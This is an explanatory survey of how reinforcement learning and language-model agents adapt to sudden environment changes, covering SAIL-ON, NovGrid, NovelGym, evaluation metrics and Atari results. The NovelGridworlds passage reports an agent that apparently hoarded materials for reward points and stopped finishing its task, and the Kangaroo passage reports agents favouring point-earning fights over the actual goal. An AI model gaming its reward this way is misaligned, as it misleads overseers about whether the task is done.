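# Novelty adaptation in sequential decision making, and why it lags in-distribution performance

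## What counts as novelty for an agent?

Sequential decision making is the problem of choosing a series of actions when each action affects later choices. The system that chooses is called an agent, and it repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. Examples include a chess program, a delivery robot, and a language model that processes files by typing commands into a terminal. Engineers usually train and test an agent under the same conditions. Novelty adaptation concerns what happens when those conditions later change suddenly, without announcement, and in a way the agent never met in training. An agent adapts if it uses its new experience to change its behaviour and so regains or exceeds its earlier performance.

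Novelty adaptation goes by several other names, including open-world learning, open-world AI and online test-time adaptation. Much of its vocabulary comes from SAIL-ON, a research programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023.

### A door and two keys

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for changing grid worlds while an agent is learning in them, uses a very small world that introduces the main ideas. The agent must reach a goal square behind a locked door. There is a yellow key and a blue key, and only the yellow one opens the door.

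Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a doctoral thesis that builds on NovGrid, writes it as M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩:

- S is the set of states. In the grid world a state records where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the keys are and whether the door is open.
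- A is the set of actions, such as turning, stepping forward, picking up an object or opening a door.
- R is the reward function, which attaches a number to what the agent does in a given state. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0.
- P is the transition function. For each state and action it gives the probability of every possible next state.

The Markov assumption in this model is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The standard form adds the assumption that P and R stay the same over time, which makes the process stationary.

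A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The usual standard for a policy is its expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on its 20th step earns a return of about 0.83 from the start, and one that needs 30 steps earns about 0.75. Shorter routes are therefore better, which matters later for classifying changes. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which an agent finds a high-return policy through trial and error. In the grid world it ends up with something like: walk to the yellow key, pick it up, open the door, walk to the goal.

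Testing normally takes place in distribution, meaning that the test episodes come from the same distribution as the training episodes. The agent might start from different squares, but the yellow key still opens the door. A policy can therefore get a perfect score whether it has learned to try keys in general or only to fetch the yellow object.

After some number of episodes, the experimenter changes the rules without telling the agent, so that the yellow key does nothing and the blue key opens the door. Introducing a change like this is called novelty injection. The grid looks the same as before, so the agent can find out only by carrying the yellow key to the door and failing to get through.

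### Novelty as a transformation

Balloch defines a novelty as a "sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change" in an interactive environment, one that turns a source environment into a target environment. In MDP terms, the novelty is the transformation from MDP_source to MDP_target.

In the two-key example, the transformation changes only a few entries of P and leaves the states, actions and reward function as they were. When the agent faces the door and tries to open it, the probability that the door opens falls from 1 to 0 with the yellow key and rises from 0 to 1 with the blue key. Everything else the agent has learned about walls, movement and picking things up remains true. But the old policy now earns no reward, because every path to the reward depended on one of the entries that changed.

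Balloch's formalism divides an MDP into a domain, {S, A, P}, and a task, {R, Π*}, where Π* is the space of optimal solutions. Under this definition, the key swap changes both the domain and the task because the optimal policy changes, even though the goal square has not moved and still gives a reward of 1. Other work would say that the task has stayed the same, which can confuse readers who move between papers, but the difference is only in terminology. In both NovGrid and the thesis, the agent's mission, the number of actions, and the size and shape of the observations stay fixed across the change.

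*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), a paper for the AAAI 2020 conference, gives an early definition of the task of coping with such changes. The agent has an architecture, expertise that supports acceptable performance in some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes degrade that performance. It must determine when the changes occurred and revise its expertise to make performance acceptable again. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal work that strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent run down its batteries. He assumes the changes last long enough to be worth learning. He also argues that only some of the vehicle's expertise will have gone wrong, so relearning everything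 from scratch would be wasteful and too slow.

Langley's definition requires performance to get worse, but Balloch's does not. If the door in the grid world were unlocked, the old policy would still collect the key it no longer needed and reach the goal, so its return would not fall. Balloch counts this change as a novelty, while Langley's problem statement excludes it. The broader definition seems preferable, since an agent that never notices an easier route has also failed to adapt. However, an experiment that looks only for a drop in score can't detect this failure, because a drop shows only that an old solution was lost.

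### Novel to whom?

Both definitions describe a change in the environment, but whether the change matters depends on the agent. The original call for proposals for SAIL-ON included the agent in its definition. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) quotes it as defining novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. The same paper gives an example from Monopoly in which a new colour replaces an old one on the board. A program that cannot adapt could keep playing, as long as the unfamiliar colour name did not crash it.

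Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) call novelty "intrinsically agent-relative" in their paper on *NovelGym*, another grid-world test environment. Something is novel to an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. If the layout of a grid world is flipped, the change is novel to an agent that navigates by a fixed map, but may not be to one with a LiDAR-like sensor that measures distances to nearby objects. Whether a novelty matters also depends on the task. The height of a lamp may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner, but it doesn't affect cleaning the floor.

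*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz et al., 2021) gives the most careful treatment. It distinguishes the state of the world, what reaches the agent through its sensors, and the agent's internal state. A world state is a world novelty if its dissimilarity from every world state in the agent's past experience exceeds a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same kind of test, applied to the sensor output. An agent novelty is an input that the agent cannot match to any of its known internal states, or that it flags as new. The measures of dissimilarity depend on the task, so changing the task can change what is novel.

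To this they add regret, which is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action available. They illustrate it with CartPole, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took a near-optimal agent that simulates one step ahead with a fixed model of the physics, then changed the real physics without updating the model. Moderate changes to gravity or the strength of the push made the agent's predictions wrong but, to their surprise, didn't hurt its performance. A constant sideways force on the cart did. A wrong model does no harm if the agent still chooses the right action, and they suggest that the sideways force hurt performance because it changes which push is right.

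Boult and colleagues call a novelty "managed" when it causes the agent little or no regret. They call a change a nuisance novelty when its world regret and observation regret differ significantly. Only an oracle with access to the true state can compute world regret, while observation regret is measured against the best that anyone could do with the observed data. For example, an environment might contain a second cart and pole that the agent cannot see and that never touch the first. Altering the hidden pole is harmless. But if the examiner also marks the agent down for failing to report the alteration, world regret rises while observation regret stays at zero, making the change a nuisance. Such cases spoil an evaluation because they penalise an agent for something it could not have known.

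Balloch uses "nuisance novelty" more loosely, for any change that leaves the optimal solution the same, which is closer to what Boult and colleagues call "managed". This looser sense is also useful, but a change that doesn't affect the best policy can still affect a particular agent. For example, repainting the floor of the grid world would not alter the best route, but a neural network that reads raw pixels might no longer find it.

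In contrast to the agent-relative view, *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) treats novelty as a difference between two environments, independent of any agent and even of time. This is practical because an experimenter can specify and generate changes without knowing anything about the agents that will face them, but many of the changes will not matter to a given agent. NovelGym in effect keeps both ideas. The experimenter controls a transformation of the environment, E to E′, which may or may not produce novelty for a particular agent.

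In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) go further and define novelty relative to a single successful attempt by a language-model agent. They take a record of the agent completing a task in a software terminal and look for an assumption it made that the instructions didn't guarantee. For example, if the agent assumed it could write its output to a certain directory, the novelty might make that directory read-only. The instructions and success criterion stay the same, and the researchers keep the altered task only if a reference solution to the original now fails and an adapted one succeeds. This filters out changes that are irrelevant or make the task impossible. The altered task may still not be novel for every agent tested, because another model may reach the goal without relying on the original model's assumption.

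### Kinds of change

NovGrid sorts novelties along three dimensions: whether the change affects objects or actions, whether it concerns a property of a single thing (unary) or a relation between things (non-unary, or relational), and how it affects the best solution. A barrier novelty makes the best solution longer, a delta novelty changes it but keeps its length the same, and a shortcut novelty makes it shorter. The toolkit comes with 11 ready-made novelties, one of which runs in both directions and so covers two of the twelve possible combinations.

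| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, unary | An unlocked door is now locked | The goal is in a different place | A locked door is now unlocked |
| Object, relational | The door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava no longer harms the agent |
| Action, unary | The agent must give the pick-up command twice | The agent could handle only yellow objects, now only blue ones | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |
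| Action, relational | Actions that always worked now sometimes fail | Carrying an object changes the agent's speed | One forward move covers two squares |

The key swap is a relational object novelty and a delta. Some of the other classifications look debatable. Moving the goal keeps the best route the same length only if the new square is as far away as the old one, and a speed penalty for carrying things could lengthen or shorten the solution depending on its size. Barrier, delta and shortcut therefore describe a change in a particular layout. Balloch concedes a related weakness, that the scheme does not quantify how far apart the source and target MDPs are. The distinction between barriers, deltas and shortcuts is still the most useful of the three dimensions because it bears directly on what the agent experiences. A barrier or a delta can make the old policy fail outright, while the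 agent may see no sign of a shortcut.

SAIL-ON arrived at a different scheme after several revisions. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the final version, which has eight types of novelty in three groups. The first group covers single entities (objects, agents and actions). The second covers relations and interactions between several entities. The third, which the programme called complex phenomena, covers environment, goals and events. Holder and colleagues illustrate each type with chess. Swapping the starting positions of rooks and bishops changes relations. If capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the player's own, the interactions have changed. A rule that a player wins by capturing one piece of each type changes the goals.

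The eight types include changes that NovGrid deliberately excludes, notably changes to other agents' behaviour and to the objective. They classify a change by where it occurs in the world, not by whether it makes the best solution longer or shorter, and they do not rank changes by difficulty. Langley had hypothesised that agents would recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. Holder and colleagues, writing after the programme had ended, say that there is still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

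### Responding to a change

An agent can handle a change through robustness or adaptation. A robust agent maintains its performance without altering its policy. If the yellow key worked in some training episodes and the blue key in others, the agent may well have learned to try one key and, if the door stays shut, fetch the other. The key swap then adds a few steps but requires no learning. An agent that adapts changes its policy in response to new experience. If it trained only with the yellow key, it will fail at the door, perhaps many times, until it happens to try the blue one and its learning algorithm begins to shift the policy.

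Balloch finds robustness attractive because it is simple, since widening the range of training conditions can be enough. But training cannot cover every condition, and a complex environment may require more data and computing power than is available. Adaptation does not require anyone to have foreseen the kind of change. In practice robustness and adaptation mix, and a score measured after the change may not show which of them produced it. They are hardest to distinguish in language-model agents. Singh and colleagues say an agent adapts when it revises its strategy mid-task and still completes the original task, even though the underlying model is not retrained during the attempt.

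Adaptation is also distinct from detection, which is noticing that the environment has changed, and characterisation, which is working out what has changed. At the locked door, the agent detects the novelty when it registers that something is wrong beyond ordinary bad luck, characterises it when it concludes that the blue key has replaced the yellow one, and adapts when it goes to get the blue key. In this example the three look like steps in a fixed order, and *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) presents them that way, stating that an agent must detect and characterise novelties in order to accommodate them. Langley's design has a similar sequence, in which one component monitors for anomalies, another diagnoses their cause and a third repairs the faulty expertise.

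Balloch denies that either detection or characterisation is necessary, at least as an explicit step. A reinforcement learner that never stops updating its policy can come to favour the blue key simply because the yellow one no longer leads to reward. The SAIL-ON results mostly support him. Holder and colleagues report that performance after a novelty did not directly depend on detecting it accurately, and that teams' methods for characterising novelties did not significantly improve adaptation. They present these as lessons from three rounds of evaluation and give no effect sizes. The finding may also partly reflect the agents of the time, since Singh and colleagues observe that the language models that adapt best are better at diagnosing a change from the evidence.

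Novelty adaptation is close to several better-known research problems. *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty* (Clary, 2023) lists few-shot learning, transfer learning, domain adaptation and concept drift as related. Zero-shot generalisation tests robustness, measuring how an agent performs in unfamiliar conditions with no chance to learn there. Continual learning trains an agent on a sequence of tasks and tests it on all of them, so catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old skills when a network trains on new data) is a failure. In novelty adaptation only performance in the present world counts, so an agent isn't penalised for forgetting skills that only the old world required. Gradual drift, such as a robot's sensor slowly losing calibration, lacks the sudden break. A series of small jumps can approximate it, but Balloch regards continuous change as outside what his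 definitions properly handle. Much of industry retrains offline instead. Developers of self-driving cars, an example from Holder and colleagues, gather data from a whole fleet, retrain the model and release a new version. This works when there is time and someone to do it, but Balloch points out that the deployed agent keeps performing badly in the changed environment while the data is being collected.

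## How is adaptation to novelty measured?

When the environment changes, an agent may lose a little or all of its performance, and it may then recover quickly, slowly or never. A single score taken after the change doesn't separate the initial loss from the recovery. Researchers therefore record the agent's score over time, before and after the change, and usually compare it with another agent's. SAIL-ON produced an elaborate procedure for this. NovGrid and NovelGym take similar measurements from a learning curve.

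### SAIL-ON and its firewall

In DARPA's 2019 announcement of SAIL-ON, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, programme manager Ted Senator asked how an AI system would cope if the rules of chess changed mid-game. DARPA wanted agents that could handle such changes without retraining on a large data set, and software that could generate novel situations to test them.

For its SAIL-ON program, DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. Holder and colleagues explain that in earlier work the same people often designed and evaluated an agent, so the novelties were not truly unanticipated. A designer who knows that the blue key will replace the yellow one can build an agent that tries every key, and the test then measures the designer's foresight. In SAIL-ON, the evaluation teams kept the novelties, and their schemes for generating them, secret from the design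 teams.

Every agent also had to work in several domains, which made tricks for one game less useful. The interactive domains were CartPole, Monopoly, Angry Birds (a puzzle game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs behind blocks), PolyCraft (a world resembling Minecraft) and ViZDoom (based on the shooting game Doom). There were also image and activity recognition tasks, in which the agent does not act on its surroundings. Each of the three major evaluations added domains and types of novelty. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military domain.

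### One trial, step by step

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the protocol in detail. With a game as the task, a trial goes like this:

1. The tested agent trains on ordinary games. A baseline agent, which is a strong existing player with no machinery for handling novelty, also knows only the ordinary game.
2. The trial opens with a run of ordinary games. The agent does not know how many there will be.
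3. At some point the evaluators inject a novelty, and every later game in the trial contains it. They do not tell the agent.
4. The agent plays each game once, in a fixed order, and may learn as it goes. For each game it reports a probability that the world has changed, and the evaluators record this alongside its score.
5. After the trial the agent goes back to its initial trained state, so nothing it learned carries over to the next one.

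Evaluators repeat this many times, introducing the novelty at different points. In one Angry Birds experiment, Pinto and colleagues used 18 novelties with 50 trials each. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary games followed by 100 changed ones, or about 100,000 games per agent in total.

Pinto and colleagues assume the agent has been told that a change happens only once in a trial, so it can watch for one change without having to prepare for a second. Resetting the agent keeps the trials comparable, but the protocol therefore measures only recovery from one change, not whether an agent gets better at adapting with practice.

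### Scoring detection

SAIL-ON used three detection metrics:

- CDT is the fraction of correctly detected trials, in which the agent reports a change after it has happened and never before.
- FP is the fraction of trials with at least one false alarm before the change.
- FN-CDT is the average number of changed games that pass before the agent notices, counting only the correctly detected trials.

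Suppose that an agent reports novelty too early in two of ten trials, never reports it in another two, and reports it correctly in the other six after an average delay of five games. Its CDT is 0.6, its FP is 0.2 and its FN-CDT is 5.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because the games come in order and most of them are changed. If a trial has 10 ordinary games followed by 100 changed ones, an agent that reports novelty from the first game labels 91% of the games correctly without detecting anything. Pinto and colleagues found less extreme cases in their data. One agent had an accuracy of 0.93 on a novelty for which it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. Two other cases had the same accuracy, 0.35, but the share of correctly detected trials was 44% in one and 74% in the other.

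FN-CDT can also mislead if read alone, because it leaves out every trial the agent got wrong. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, describes a test environment based on a clone of Angry Birds and reports the results of a 2021 competition held in it. One agent, BamBirds, needed only one changed game to detect a novelty, but it detected novelty correctly in just 6% of trials. Another, HYDRA, needed almost ten games and was correct in 83%.

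The competition also shows why detection and performance need separate scores. OpenMIND had the best combined score for speed and reliability of detection, yet came fifth of six on points won in the changed games. BamBirds, which hardly ever detected novelty correctly, finished ahead of it. Points don't measure adaptation well either. The organisers added up the points from changed games, so an agent that was good at ordinary Angry Birds could do well without ever adapting.

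### Scoring performance against a baseline

SAIL-ON's other five metrics use the baseline agent to correct for this. They are versions of two formulas, novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI):

NRP = tested agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before the change

PTI = tested agent's score after the change ÷ (tested agent's score after the change + baseline's score after the change)

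An NRP of 1 means that the tested agent has reached the baseline's normal standard. A PTI of 0.5 means that the two agents do equally well in the changed world. Some invented results, with the percentage of games won as the score, show how the formulas behave:

| Case | Baseline before | Baseline after | Tested agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial recovery | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.625 | 0.71 |
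| Near-total failure | 80% | 1% | 2% | 0.025 | 0.67 |
| Harmless change | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the tested agent reaches just under two thirds of the normal standard and wins two and a half times as many games as the baseline. In the second, both agents perform far worse, but PTI barely changes because it depends only on the ratio between their scores. If the baseline won no games, a single win would give the tested agent a PTI of 1. A high PTI is therefore hard to interpret without the NRP.

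NRP's own weakness is that it depends on the best score achievable after the change. Pinto and colleagues call a novelty a hazard if it lowers that score, a bonus if it raises it, and neutral otherwise. If a hazard caps the win rate at 40%, a perfect agent gets an NRP of only 0.5 against a baseline that won 80% of games before the change. With a bonus, an agent can score above 1 without adapting. PTI avoids this problem by comparing the agent and the baseline in the same changed environment.

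NRP is also not defined the same way in every paper, which matters when comparing results. Pinto and colleagues defined it as a share, adding the baseline's earlier score to the denominator, so parity is 0.5. Under that definition, the partial recovery in the table would score 0.38.

Neither formula includes the tested agent's own score from before the change. An agent whose win rate falls from 100% to 80% still has a perfect NRP of 1 against the same baseline. A weak baseline also inflates both numbers. For Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues averaged the scores of three agents from past competitions, since none was clearly the best. Agents can also be compared with people, and Holder and colleagues report that people still outperform agents on NovPhy, a later set of physics novelties in the same game.

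### Robust or adapting?

SAIL-ON applied the two formulas to different portions of the changed games. The overall versions, ONRP and OPTI, cover all the changed games. The initial versions, INRP and IPTI, cover the first 10%, and the asymptotic version, APTI, covers the last 10%.

The overall scores cannot distinguish a robust agent from one that adapts. Suppose a robust agent wins 50% of the changed games throughout, while an adapting agent wins 20% of the first tenth and 70% of the last tenth, and also averages 50%. If the baseline wins 80% before the change and 20% throughout the changed games, both agents have an ONRP of 0.625 and an OPTI of 0.71. The robust agent's PTI is 0.71 in every window, while the adapting agent's rises from 0.50 to 0.78.

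Pinto and colleagues proposed a more direct test, double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), which is not one of SAIL-ON's eight metrics. DNRP is the agent's late score divided by the sum of its early and late scores, where both scores are measured after the change. In the example, the robust agent gets 0.50 and the adapting agent gets 0.78.

Even this can't settle every case. Pinto and colleagues tested one agent on a hazard novelty, and it finished well above the baseline, with 0.74 of their combined late scores, but its DNRP was 0.50. They conclude that it had adapted, which may be right if it did so within the first few games. But an agent with a fixed strategy that happened to suit the changed game would produce the same numbers, and Holder and colleagues say that SAIL-ON found such agents. A better check is to run the same agent again with its learning switched off. The baseline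 can't serve as this control because it is a different agent.

### Measures taken from a learning curve

NovGrid includes such a control. Balloch and colleagues built four metrics into the toolkit:

- Resilience is the score of the old policy in the changed world, with learning switched off, minus the score of an agent that acts at random.
- One-shot adaptive performance is the agent's score after a single episode of experience with the change.
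- Adaptive efficiency is the number of interactions the agent needs before its performance levels off again.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which it settles.

They illustrated these measures with the two-key world on a 6×6 grid and an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. After 500,000 training steps, they swapped the keys. Resilience was 0.05, on a task where a random agent always earned 0, so the old policy was almost useless. The score rose to 0.22 after one episode of learning and levelled off at around 0.8 about 300,000 steps after the swap. Such a large recovery from such low resilience is good evidence that the agent adapted.

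Balloch's thesis later redefined resilience as the drop from the agent's best score before the change to the old policy's score after it. A high value is good under the 2022 definition but bad under the later one, so the two can't be compared directly. The thesis also defines adaptive efficiency more precisely, as the number of steps needed to reach 95% of maximum performance on the changed task.

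A measure of adaptation speed needs a rule for agents that never recover. Balloch's averages for adaptive efficiency leave out runs that failed to converge on both tasks, which can make an unreliable method look better than it is. For example, when lava became safe to cross, an exploration method called ICM tied for the fastest adaptation at 20,500 steps, yet Balloch writes that it did not find the shortcut consistently. An agent that settles for its old route may also count as having converged immediately.

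Balloch's transfer area under the curve, or Tr-AUC, tries to put the whole process into one number:

Tr-AUC = ½ × (final score on the original task + average score while adapting to the changed task)

An agent that recovers early gets a higher average because it spends more of the period at a high score. Balloch includes the original task so that a method can't look good by doing well on one task at the expense of the other. But the sum of the two terms doesn't show how much the score fell. An agent that scores 1.0 before the change and averages 0.6 after it gets a Tr-AUC of 0.8, and so does an agent that scores 0.8 throughout.

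In NovelGym, Goel and colleagues report five separate metrics. The first three are the success rate before the change, the success rate after adaptation, and the time taken to adapt. The fourth, novelty impact, is the success rate before the change minus the success rate immediately after it. This is one form of the adaptation gap, the difference between success on an original task and success on a changed one. The fifth compares how long the agent takes to complete the task before the change and after it has adapted.

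That last metric is there for shortcuts. In one NovelGym test a chest appears that contains all the ingredients the agent needs. The success rate of the reinforcement learners stayed close to 100%, so a measure based on success alone would have found nothing. Their completion time fell by about three steps on average. (The formula in the NovelGym paper subtracts the later time from the earlier one, but the published results evidently do the reverse, since they show shortcuts as negative numbers.)

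The choice of score can change the result even more. In *NovelGridworlds*, Goel, Tatiya and colleagues tested agents that gather materials to craft a bow or a pogo stick. When a fence appeared around objects in the world, their planning agent still reached its goal in every episode but took 1.16 to 1.82 times as many actions as usual, a loss that success rate alone would have missed. They also trained a reinforcement learning agent that earned 10 points for collecting an ingredient and 50 for finishing the bow, then changed the world so that breaking an object yielded two items instead of one. The agent's total reward rose, which on its own would suggest that it had adapted, but its success rate fell from 92% to 29%. They suggest that it hoarded materials for the points and did not finish the task.

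### The main test environments

The environments differ in what the experimenter can change and in how well the change is hidden. An agent's designer may know about a change that is hidden from the agent, so the table treats hiding a change from the agent and hiding it from the designer separately. The table also includes the Real World RL suite, a set of simulated control problems that Balloch used for changes to an agent's body.

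| Environment | What changes | Hidden from the agent? | Hidden from its designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovGrid | Keys, doors, lava and the effects of actions | Yes, it finds out by acting | No |
| NovelGridworlds | New objects, the yield of materials, new or scrambled actions | The timing is, but new objects are visible | No |
| NovelGym | Layout, objects, recipes, actions, their effects and their costs | Partly | No |
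| PolyCraft | Types from SAIL-ON's hierarchy | Yes | Yes, in SAIL-ON |
| Science Birds | New birds and blocks, physical properties, the colours or orientation of the scene | The timing is, but some changes are visible | Only the competition novelties |
| Monopoly | Types from SAIL-ON's hierarchy, such as the colours on the board | Yes | Yes, in SAIL-ON |
| CartPole | Physics, such as gravity or an outside force | Yes | Yes, in SAIL-ON |
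| ViZDoom | Types from SAIL-ON's hierarchy | Yes | Yes, in SAIL-ON |
| Real World RL suite | Body dimensions, such as the length of a pole or a walker's thigh | Yes, in Balloch's experiments | No |

NovelGym's entry is "partly" because of how Goel and colleagues set up their reinforcement learners. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it has none for an axe or a chest that did not exist before. When the novelty was injected, the software enlarged the agent's observation and action spaces and carried over the old weights. This made the experiment possible, but it also meant that the agent did not have to detect the change entirely on its own. NovGrid avoids the problem by keeping both spaces the same size, which rules out entirely new actions.

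A visible change also makes detection easier. The planning agent in NovelGridworlds detected every novelty it faced, but all three kinds tested were new objects, and the agent received a structured description of the world that presumably listed them. NovGrid's key swap is a harder test of detection because it changes nothing visible.

### Published novelties and unknown difficulty

Once a novelty is public, designers can train agents on it. NovGrid's ready-made novelties come with the toolkit, so an agent can practise on them beforehand and then pass the test without adapting. A researcher can also fit a method to a published set unintentionally, by tuning the method until it does well on that set.

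Science Birds deals with this by publishing 12 sample novelties and using different ones in competition. The separation is useful but incomplete, because some of the hidden novelties resembled the samples. One sample rotated the scene by 180 degrees, and one competition novelty turned the game upside down. Another sample removed the colours from the image, and a competition novelty swapped them. An agent prepared for the samples would have had an advantage. Xue and colleagues then listed all six hidden novelties with the results, which means later agents can train on those as well.

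Keeping everything secret makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this problem with SAIL-ON's firewall, though they consider the firewall essential. Software that generates fresh novelties partly solves the problem, provided that designers do not have the generator. If they do, they can train on its output, and the test then measures generalisation to new examples of a familiar kind of change.

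The other problem is judging a novelty's difficulty in advance, which SAIL-ON left unsolved. Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) ask whether one novelty is harder to deal with than another. Without an answer, we can't tell whether an agent that recovers in one environment and fails in another met a harder change in the second or is worse suited to that environment.

The amount by which an environment has changed may not be the right quantity to measure, since a change as small as the key swap can ruin the old policy. In 2022, Balloch and colleagues suggested several ways to measure the amount of change, including statistical distances between distributions, edit distance and the performance of fixed reference agents.

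Results from NovelGym show that the difficulty of a novelty depends on the agent. Goel and colleagues compared a reinforcement learner that kept training from its old weights with a hybrid agent that plans and turns to reinforcement learning when a planned action fails. One test put a fence around the trees, and another set the crafting table on fire. The hybrid needed about 66,000 steps to adapt to the fence and 252,000 to adapt to the fire, while the pure learner needed about 702,000 and 127,000. The fire was therefore harder than the fence for the hybrid but easier for the learner, so no single difficulty ranking of the two novelties fits both agents. Which agent does better on average also depends on the test set, because more fences would favour the hybrid and more fires would favour the learner.

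## How much performance do trained agents lose when the environment changes?

A reinforcement learning agent that has mastered a game can lose nearly all of its score after a change that a person would barely notice. Most studies measure only this immediate drop, with learning switched off. Fewer also measure how much performance the agent eventually regains and how much experience it needs to do so.

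### Atari games on other settings

Many Atari 2600 games have alternative modes and difficulty levels. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used these as ready-made changes to the environment. Game designers had created them decades earlier to entertain people, not to make AI agents fail.

Farebrother and colleagues studied DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action from the screen image. They trained it on the default version of four games for 50 million frames each, or about 230 hours of play at normal speed. They then tested it, without further training, on nine other versions of the games.

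In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN averaged 31.4 crossings in the default version. The same policy averaged 15.8 when some of the cars sped up and slowed down, and 0.2 with buses, extra vehicles and faster traffic.

Scores may drop partly because the new version is harder. To account for this, Farebrother and colleagues also trained fresh agents on each changed version for 50 million frames. In eight of the nine versions, the old agent earned between 4% and 64% of the fresh agent's score. In the ninth, a harder form of Freeway, neither agent scored.

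They then let the old agents continue training in the changed games. The table shows six of the nine versions.

| Change | Original game | Changed game, no retraining | After 10 million more frames | After 50 million more frames | Fresh agent, 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: faster and heavier traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 22.5 | 4.8 |
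| Space Invaders: the shields move | 699 | 259 | 618 | 926 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: aliens are invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 355 | 574 | 518 |
| Breakout: bricks are invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 221 | 497 | 1,425 |

The initial drop in performance is a poor predictor of how well an agent recovers with retraining. The old policy was almost useless in heavy Freeway traffic, yet it gave the agent a large head start once training resumed, perhaps because it already tended to move up the screen. In Breakout, the agent performed much worse after the first 10 million frames of retraining than the original policy did without any. In Hero, earlier training apparently hurt the agent, which finished retraining far below one trained from scratch.

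How an agent is trained on the original game also affects its recovery. Farebrother and colleagues repeated the experiment with two standard methods for reducing overfitting, dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large weights. These sometimes lowered the score in the original game, but after 50 million frames of retraining, the Hero agent scored 4,105, compared with 497 without them.

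More training on the original game could even lower the agent's score in modified versions. Farebrother and colleagues trained the Freeway policy without these precautions and tested it at regular intervals. Its score in the default version kept improving, but its score in the two versions with heavier traffic rose at first and then fell.

### Easier versions of the same games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents that had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and tested them, without further learning, on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations simplified the game, so that a drop in performance could not be blamed on added difficulty. The researchers' software, HackAtari, makes these changes by overwriting values in the console's memory during play, for example to stop the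 cars or hold an opponent still.

They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the changed version for 15. The final analysis covered 128 people.

The table compares them with agents trained by PPO and by IMPALA, a method designed for training on many machines at once. Each cell gives the score before and after the change.

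| Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
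| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields shifted by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in the other two. The agents usually got worse, and some of their largest losses followed colour changes that didn't affect the rules. In Boxing, PPO went from winning almost every exchange to doing no better than an agent pressing buttons at random. When a version of PPO received the positions and shapes of objects instead of raw pixels, its score fell only from 94 to 80. But object-based agents still failed after most gameplay changes.

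In Kangaroo, the aim is to bring a mother kangaroo to her joey, but players also earn points for punching enemies. Removing the enemies takes away those points, so some of the loss was unavoidable. However, the player could still collect fruit and walk safely to the joey, so the lost points do not explain a score of zero. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to prioritise fighting over the rescue.

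IMPALA held up best among the agents that learned from pixels. It lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, but it had started so far ahead that its average across the changed games stayed above the level of professional game testers. In Breakout, it lost three quarters of its score and still beat the people in the study by 76 to 10.

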